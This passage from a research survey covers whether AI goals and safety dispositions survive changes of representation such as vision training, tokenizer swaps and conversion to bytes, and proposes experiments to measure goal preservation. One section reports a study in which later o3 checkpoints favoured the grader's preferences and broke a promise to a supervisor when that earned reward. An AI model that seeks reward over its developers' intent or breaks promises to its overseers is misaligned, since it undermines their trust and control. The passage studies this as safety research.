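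Using a direction learned from text raised Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% when it was asked to describe unsafe pictures, and from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones. Qwen3.5 9B's refusal rate for unsafe pictures rose from 22.9% to 51.1%, but its accuracy on a general image benchmark fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The direction therefore still distinguished unsafe pictures, even though both models usually described them when it wasn't used. But describing a disturbing picture is not always harmful, so a higher refusal rate here doesn't necessarily mean that the model is closer to its intended objective.

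### Changes to the weights

The rival explanation is that training on images weakened the disposition itself. Lee and colleagues' model gave more harmful answers even to plain text, which unfamiliar inputs can't explain. The researchers found large changes in layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusal. Freezing these layers during vision training reduced harmful answers to text requests but helped only modestly with images. Freezing the layers above them, which had changed even more, did not prevent the increase in harmful answers.

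These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Changes to the weights account for the decline on text, and images cause additional failures even when the most relevant layers stay fixed. Liu and colleagues' comparison can't detect the effect of changing the weights, because their text-only requests also went through the finished vision-language model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) shows that such a model is a poor substitute for the original language model. Given only text, LLaVA was less accurate than Vicuna, the language model it was built from, and its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right.

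Developers can also add examples of refusal to the training data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced a dataset for this purpose, VLGuard, and attributed the decline to both harmful training examples and forgetting. Lee and colleagues' results with filtered data suggest that the decline can happen without harmful examples. Lee and colleagues also tested VLGuard in two ways.

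| Training | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision data only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| VLGuard mixed with the vision data | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| VLGuard after the vision data | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Training on VLGuard afterwards also lowered the model's average score on image benchmarks from 64.3% to 42.3%. The researchers got a better balance by averaging the weights of this cautious model (40%) with those of a model trained further on conversations about images (60%). Good refusal rates after such training show that developers can restore the behaviour, but they don't show that the original disposition survived.

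### From tokens to bytes

Developers can also change the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. A tokenizer might treat "unhappy" as one token, as "un" and "happy", or as seven bytes. Each encoding preserves the text exactly, so changing the tokenizer is a representation shift that neither adds nor removes information. It can still make some distinctions, such as how a word is spelled, easier for the model to use.

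*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that safety training can fail to carry over when a model receives the same text split into different tokens.

To switch a trained model to a new tokenizer, developers replace its table of token vectors and its output layer, then continue training. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) treats this as distillation in which the teacher is the same model with its old tokenizer. The two versions have different vocabularies, so the method compares the probabilities they give to the same stretch of text. If the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "happy" a probability of 0.4, a student with a single token for "unhappy" should give it 0.2.

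How well a model follows instructions after its tokenizer is replaced depends heavily on the conversion method. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer. Its byte-level method recovered nearly all of the model's general knowledge, but the converted model scored only 30.6 on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. Models converted by two other methods, from the same original and to the same tokenizer, scored 62.8 and 58.5, close to the original's score, so the new tokenizer alone can't explain the loss.

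### A 27-billion-parameter model converted to bytes

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to read and write single bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The old vocabulary had a vector for every byte, so they could keep those vectors and start with the rest of the network unchanged. They then trained the whole language model on Wikipedia text and on dialogues and dictionary entries that the original model had written. In pilot experiments, training a model on its own current outputs had not reduced its accuracy, while training on data from other sources had reduced it by 5 to 14 percentage points.

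| Test | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval), no reasoning | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval), with reasoning | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), no reasoning | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Swapping Chinese characters, no reasoning | 13.0% | 50.5% |
| Identifying Chinese homophones, no reasoning | 96.5% | 57.5% |

The byte version became better at manipulating characters and worse at recalling how they sound. It followed instructions as well as the original when it could reason first, so its lower score without reasoning is weak evidence that it had lost the disposition to follow them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of further instruction training may explain part of the drop. In use, the byte version ignored a writing style guide in its system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), but Zhang and colleagues don't report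 whether the original followed it.

Partway through training, the researchers gave the model 12 technical terms in English, and it could not supply the Chinese term for any of them. But when they asked about the same terms in Chinese and added the English in brackets, it answered all 12 correctly. So it still had the concepts but had not yet reconnected them to the Chinese words. By a later checkpoint, it could supply all 12 Chinese terms.

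The benchmarks didn't test refusals or preferences between answers, so the results don't show whether the byte version still declines harmful requests. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, are unusual in testing safety as well as instruction following after a change of vocabulary. They add tokens for a new language to a chat model and warn that further training on ordinary text can make the model forget how to chat. To counter this, they inject information from the original chat model during adaptation.

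Another way to carry a disposition across is to copy the weight changes that produced it. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte-level version of the language model Olmo 3. Its developers took a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights, and added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. If a weight was 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 after that training, a corresponding Bolmo weight of 0.48 became 0.51. Bolmo became better at following instructions without any extra training, even though the weight changes came from a model that read tokens.

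## Experiments that could measure goal preservation

To test goal preservation directly, experimenters have to refine an agent's representation and measure the agent's preferences as well as its score. They also need a comparison agent whose representation is not refined.

### Branching from one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent at one moment of training. Researchers could start from one and proceed as follows:

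1. Train an agent on a coarse representation until its performance levels off, and save a checkpoint.
2. Make two copies. Refine the representation in one and leave the other alone.
3. Test both copies before any further training.
4. Train both for the same number of steps, with the same tasks, reward and learning rate.
5. Test both again, at several points, in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions.

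The copies had the same early training, so chance variation during that period can't explain a difference between them. The unrefined copy shows how much the goal drifts with further training alone.

The training tasks in step 4 should not include situations where the candidate goals conflict. Otherwise the reward would train both copies toward one goal and could hide a change.

Three more agents help to explain any difference.

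| Extra agent | Representation | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded copy | The old information in a new form | Whether any change of encoding disturbs the goal |
| Irrelevantly refined copy | New distinctions that have nothing to do with the goal | Whether any added information disturbs it |
| Fresh agent | The fine representation from the start | Which goal the agent learns without a coarse beginning |

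The fresh agent should train for as many steps as the other agents' two stages combined. If its goal differs from the refined copy's, the coarse first stage probably had a lasting effect.

If the new inputs have weights of zero, as in OpenAI's surgery, the refined copy must act exactly as before, so any difference in the immediate test comes from a bug. With inexact methods, the immediate test can also detect a change in the goal that training would later reverse. The later tests show whether the goal changes as the agent learns to use its new distinctions.

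### Counting choices and counting runs

The simplest measure is Brown and Young's choice test, with one object for each candidate goal. Suppose the unrefined copy reaches object A in 60 of 100 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A refined copy that reaches A in 30, B in 10 and neither in 60 has probably lost skill, because it still reaches A three times as often as B. A refined copy that reaches A in 20, B in 60 and neither in 20 has probably changed its goal.

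This test can mislead if the refinement makes only A harder to recognise, which would look like a new preference for B. Testing each object alone helps distinguish the two. If the agent still fails to reach A, researchers can reward a copy of the agent for reaching it. A copy that succeeds within a few episodes probably had the skill already.

Chance also produces differences. Suppose the true share of choices for A is 50% in one group of episodes and 60% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

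(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 episodes.

The standard test, which estimates the variance slightly differently, needs about 390. Detecting a shift from 90% to 80% needs only about 200, because results vary less when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

These numbers come from two agents, which is too few to infer the general effect of refinement, because agents that differ only in their random seed can have different preferences. If the share for A varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two runs with identical treatment would typically differ by about 21 points, and running more episodes would not reduce that difference. Detecting an average shift of 10 points would take about 35 independent runs per group.

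Copying checkpoints reduces this number, because researchers can compare each refined copy with an unrefined copy of the same checkpoint. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, about ten pairs are enough, provided each pair comes from a separately trained checkpoint.

Researchers should decide in advance how large a shift in the goal would matter, and conclude that the goal survived only if the confidence interval for the shift excludes values that large or larger. If the experiment is too small to detect such a shift, finding no difference is not evidence that the goal was preserved.

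### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Counting choices works best when the candidate goals are separate objects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more general measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

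For a utility function U, the method considers a range of model agents. Each reaches a certain expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the model agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets how reliably it pursues U. The score of a real policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/n))],

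where the sum covers the agent's decisions, a is the action it takes, π_β(a) is the probability the model gives that action, and n is the number of available actions. The expectation is over the real policy's behaviour.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model assigns that move a probability of 0.8. Under this model, the average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19.

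| Moves toward the cheese | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The ordinary score doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, because β can be negative. A mouse that switched from seeking cheese to avoiding it could therefore keep the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random on U. A test of goal preservation should use this signed version.

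The score also combines goal and skill, so a fall from 0.69 to 0.19 could mean that the mouse has become less skilled. A second score, computed for whichever utility function best predicts the agent, helps distinguish a loss of skill from a change of goal. When MacDermott and colleagues made a policy increasingly random in a small gridworld with a cliff, both scores fell toward zero. If the score for the old goal falls while the best available score stays high, the agent is more likely to have a new goal.

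Broad goals complicate this comparison. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for the true goal fell, because more policies could succeed by chance. The highest score among the candidate goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and a narrower goal predicted this well. Researchers should therefore compare scores for the same goal before and after refinement, rather than compare a broad goal with a narrow one.

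Refinement also complicates the measurement, because the model agents must have the same information as the real one. In the earlier example, an agent that couldn't distinguish s1 from s2 always went right, which was the best it could do. Its MEG is 0.69, the maximum, if the model agents can't distinguish the states either, but only about 0.02 if they can, because going right in s1 then looks like a mistake. After the split, an agent that acts optimally in both states scores 0.69. An analyst who used the fine states throughout would therefore report a large rise in goal-directedness, even though the agent had maximised the same reward all along.

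MEG also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different places, so both copies should start from the same varied set of positions. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the environment, and may be intractable in complex environments.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to recognise policies that are nearly optimal for some reward function, especially one that rewards only a few states. The classifier could help detect a loss of coherent behaviour, but an agent that switched goals but still behaved coherently could score equally well before and after the switch.

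### Inferring rewards and comparing them

Researchers could instead infer a reward function from each copy's behaviour and measure the distance between the two. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because different reward functions can express the same preferences. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high Φ, but loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves.

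*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by potential shaping or positive rescaling. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form without shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the results over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

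*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also account for how the environment behaves. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among A, B and C. One reward function gives them 3, 2 and 1, and the other gives 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Dividing each by its length, √2, and measuring the distance between the results gives 1, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart.

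The agent goes to A under either reward function, so its usual score would not reveal the difference. But if A became unreachable, the agent would go to B under one function and to C under the other. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to argue for comparing reward functions directly.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Distances estimated from samples can still be much too high. In a simulated robot arm task, two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, and opposite ones had 1.7. Skalse and colleagues think this happened because sampling noise can only add to the distance. Researchers should therefore infer the reward twice from the same copy and use the distance between the two results as the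 baseline.

According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC also has the practical problem of evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those used to learn them, where the rewards may be inaccurate.

Inferring the rewards is the harder problem. If both copies always go to A, their behaviour doesn't show how they rank B and C. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

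A reward inferred in one environment may be useless in another. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible in the new environment. Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. Coarse and fine abstract states have different transition probabilities, so researchers comparing rewards inferred before and after the representation changes should infer both over the same underlying states.

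Researchers then have to model what the coarse agent can't see. A common method assumes that the agent usually picks good actions and sometimes makes random mistakes. Skalse and Abate show that this method still ranks policies correctly if it misjudges how random the agent is, but that it isn't robust to any other kind of error. Failing to distinguish two states is a different kind of error because it produces the same mistake every time.

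Mindermann and Armstrong's objection to inferring goals from behaviour applies here too. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does perfectly explains any policy. So does a reward of −1 for the same actions, combined with a planner that always picks the worst option. Neither preferring simple explanations nor testing in more environments rules these out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains how uncertainty about the agent's model of the world adds to the problem.

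This problem is less serious with copied checkpoints, because researchers can use the same assumptions for both agents. But if refinement made one copy worse at planning, researchers using those assumptions could mistake its planning errors for a change in reward.

*IR³* (2026) infers a reward from the difference between two policies. It was designed for language models before and after training on human feedback, and it assumes that

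new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the unrefined copy turns left half the time and the refined copy turns left 80% of the time. With β = 1, the inferred reward for left exceeds that for right by ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 1.39. This would help locate where the copies differ, but if the refined copy started bumping into walls, the method would infer a reward for doing so.

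### Probes of internal features

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside an agent's network to predict something, such as the direction of the agent's target. It could in principle detect a goal without waiting for the agent to act on it.

Refining the representation can break a probe without changing the goal. Suppose a network represents a target on the left as (1, 0) and one on the right as (−1, 0), and the probe uses the first number. After further training, the network represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe now gets 0 in both cases, even though the network still has the information and may use it as before. If the probe also fails on the re-encoded copy while that copy's choices stay the same, the failure is not evidence that the goal changed.

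Training a new probe for each copy fixes this, but the new probe may decode information that the policy no longer uses. It may also predict the target from the maze itself, since the agent's next move is often obvious from its surroundings. Researchers should check that the probe outperforms one trained on the raw observations.

Changing the feature provides stronger evidence. If researchers replace the code for "left" with the code for "right" and the agent turns the other way, the feature helps control its behaviour. If this works in both copies of the agent, using a separate probe for each, the same kind of internal target probably guides both. Researchers would still need choice tests to find out which objects the agent treats as targets, because this experiment shows only how the network represents a target's direction.

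### Changing beliefs about what each party wants

In a maze, researchers can move objects so that two goals lead to different behaviour. This is harder with language models. A model whose goal is a high score from the program grading its answers behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Researchers can construct cases where the two goals conflict, but a capable model may recognise these as tests.

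*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these goals by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In these documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the company's leadership preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks and checked whether each followed the grader's preference or the leadership's.

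Giving the grader and users opposite preferences makes it possible to tell which of them a model is trying to please. Describing only the grader's preference did not work because models tended to infer that other people wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users might also follow the grader's style.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They tested three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

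Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

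The leadership had the opposite preference in each case. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the late gap is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.2. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for their style tests because raw percentages can't change much as they approach 0% or 100%.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, but in three of four evaluations it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, though the model had still moved toward users compared with the original. The method is therefore more reliable for measuring changes between checkpoints than for deciding which party a single model favours.

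Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, which could have increased the gap. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the claims correctly, few answers from early checkpoints remained, but the gap probably still grew. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase either.

The method is useful here mainly because it can distinguish goals that never conflict in ordinary use, without putting the conflict in the prompt. Researchers could use it on a language model before and after a tokenizer change, training both versions on the same documents. The o3 results don't isolate a change in representation, because the later checkpoints had also received more reward-based training.

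Højmark and colleagues warn that heavy training could reshape a model's internal concepts until they no longer match those in the documents. A smaller gap after a new tokenizer could therefore mean that the model's preference about the grader has weakened, or that the model no longer connects the documents with its concept of a grader. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could convert a model with a known preference in the same way. If the method still detected that preference, a smaller gap in the other model would be stronger evidence that its preference had weakened.

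The o3 study used many samples but only one training run. Each point in its main results averages 14 evaluations with about 1,800 samples each, and the estimated probability that the average gap grew is 1.000 for every pairing with the grader. But all four checkpoints come from the same run, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other training setups could give different results.

### A maze experiment with two candidate goals

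The following experiment would test whether an agent that first sees only colours keeps its goal when it starts to see shapes. It uses Brown and Young's mazes and rewards. Every training maze contains one object, a red cross, so "reach red objects" and "reach crosses" both fit the training.

In the coarse observations, every object appears as a plain square of its own colour. The network has a fourth image channel, in addition to red, green and blue, which is blank at first. The weights for this channel start at zero and stay at zero while it is blank. In the fine observations, the channel shows the outline of each object's shape.

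1. Train 20 coarse agents for 3 million steps, each with its own random seed.
2. Make four copies of each agent. In one, leave the fourth channel blank. In the others, fill it with a greyscale version of the existing image, a random floor pattern, or the shape outlines.
3. Test every copy immediately. All four copies of an agent should act identically, because the new channel has no effect yet.
4. Train every copy for another 3 million steps on the same mazes, and test it after 100,000, 1 million and 3 million steps.
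5. Train 20 fresh agents for 6 million steps with the shape outlines visible throughout.

Each test has 400 episodes with a red diamond and a blue cross at equal walking distances from the start. Another 100 episodes contain only the red cross and are used to measure skill, by comparing the agent's path with the shortest one. The agents don't learn during tests. Training takes 420 million steps in total, compared with 324 million for Brown and Young's first 108 agents.

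The rival object should be blue rather than black because the maze walls are black. The training goal should be a red cross because Brown and Young's agents sought mainly crosses after training on one. After training on a red diamond, a fresh agent would probably seek red objects, just like a refined copy that had kept its colour goal, so the two would be hard to tell apart.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts after the further training. "Less red" means the agents choose the red diamond less often than they did at the checkpoint.

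| Hypothesis | Blank | Greyscale | Floor pattern | Shapes | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early goal persists | Red diamond | Red diamond | Red diamond | Red diamond | Blue cross |
| Goal-relevant distinctions change the goal | Red diamond | Red diamond | Red diamond | Less red, more crosses | Blue cross |
| Any new information changes it | Red diamond | Red diamond | Less red | Less red | Blue cross |
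| Any new input changes it | Red diamond | Less red | Less red | Less red | Blue cross |
| Further training alone changes it | Less red | Less red | Less red | Less red | Blue cross |
| Seeing shapes costs skill, not the goal | Red diamond | Red diamond | Red diamond | More "neither", longer paths | Blue cross |

Brown and Young's projection rule predicts the first row, because red already provides all of the goal's value when shapes appear. Researchers should train the fresh agents first, because if those agents preferred the red diamond, a refined copy with the same preference would not show that starting with a coarse representation mattered.

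The refined copies might also move away from the red diamond just because its outline confuses them, since they have seen only cross outlines in training. Placing the red diamond alone in a maze would show whether they can still reach it. The researchers could also blank the fourth channel during some tests. If the agents then returned to the red diamond, their preference for red would still be there, and the shape information must have been overriding it.

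The researchers might decide in advance that a shift of 10 percentage points matters. With 20 pairs and a standard deviation of 10 points in the differences, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.7 points either way. An average difference of 2 points between the shape copies and the blank copies would then count as preservation, because the interval excludes a 10-point shift. The researchers should also publish the result for each pair, because an average fall of 10 points could mean that every agent changed slightly or that two of the 20 reversed their preference completely.
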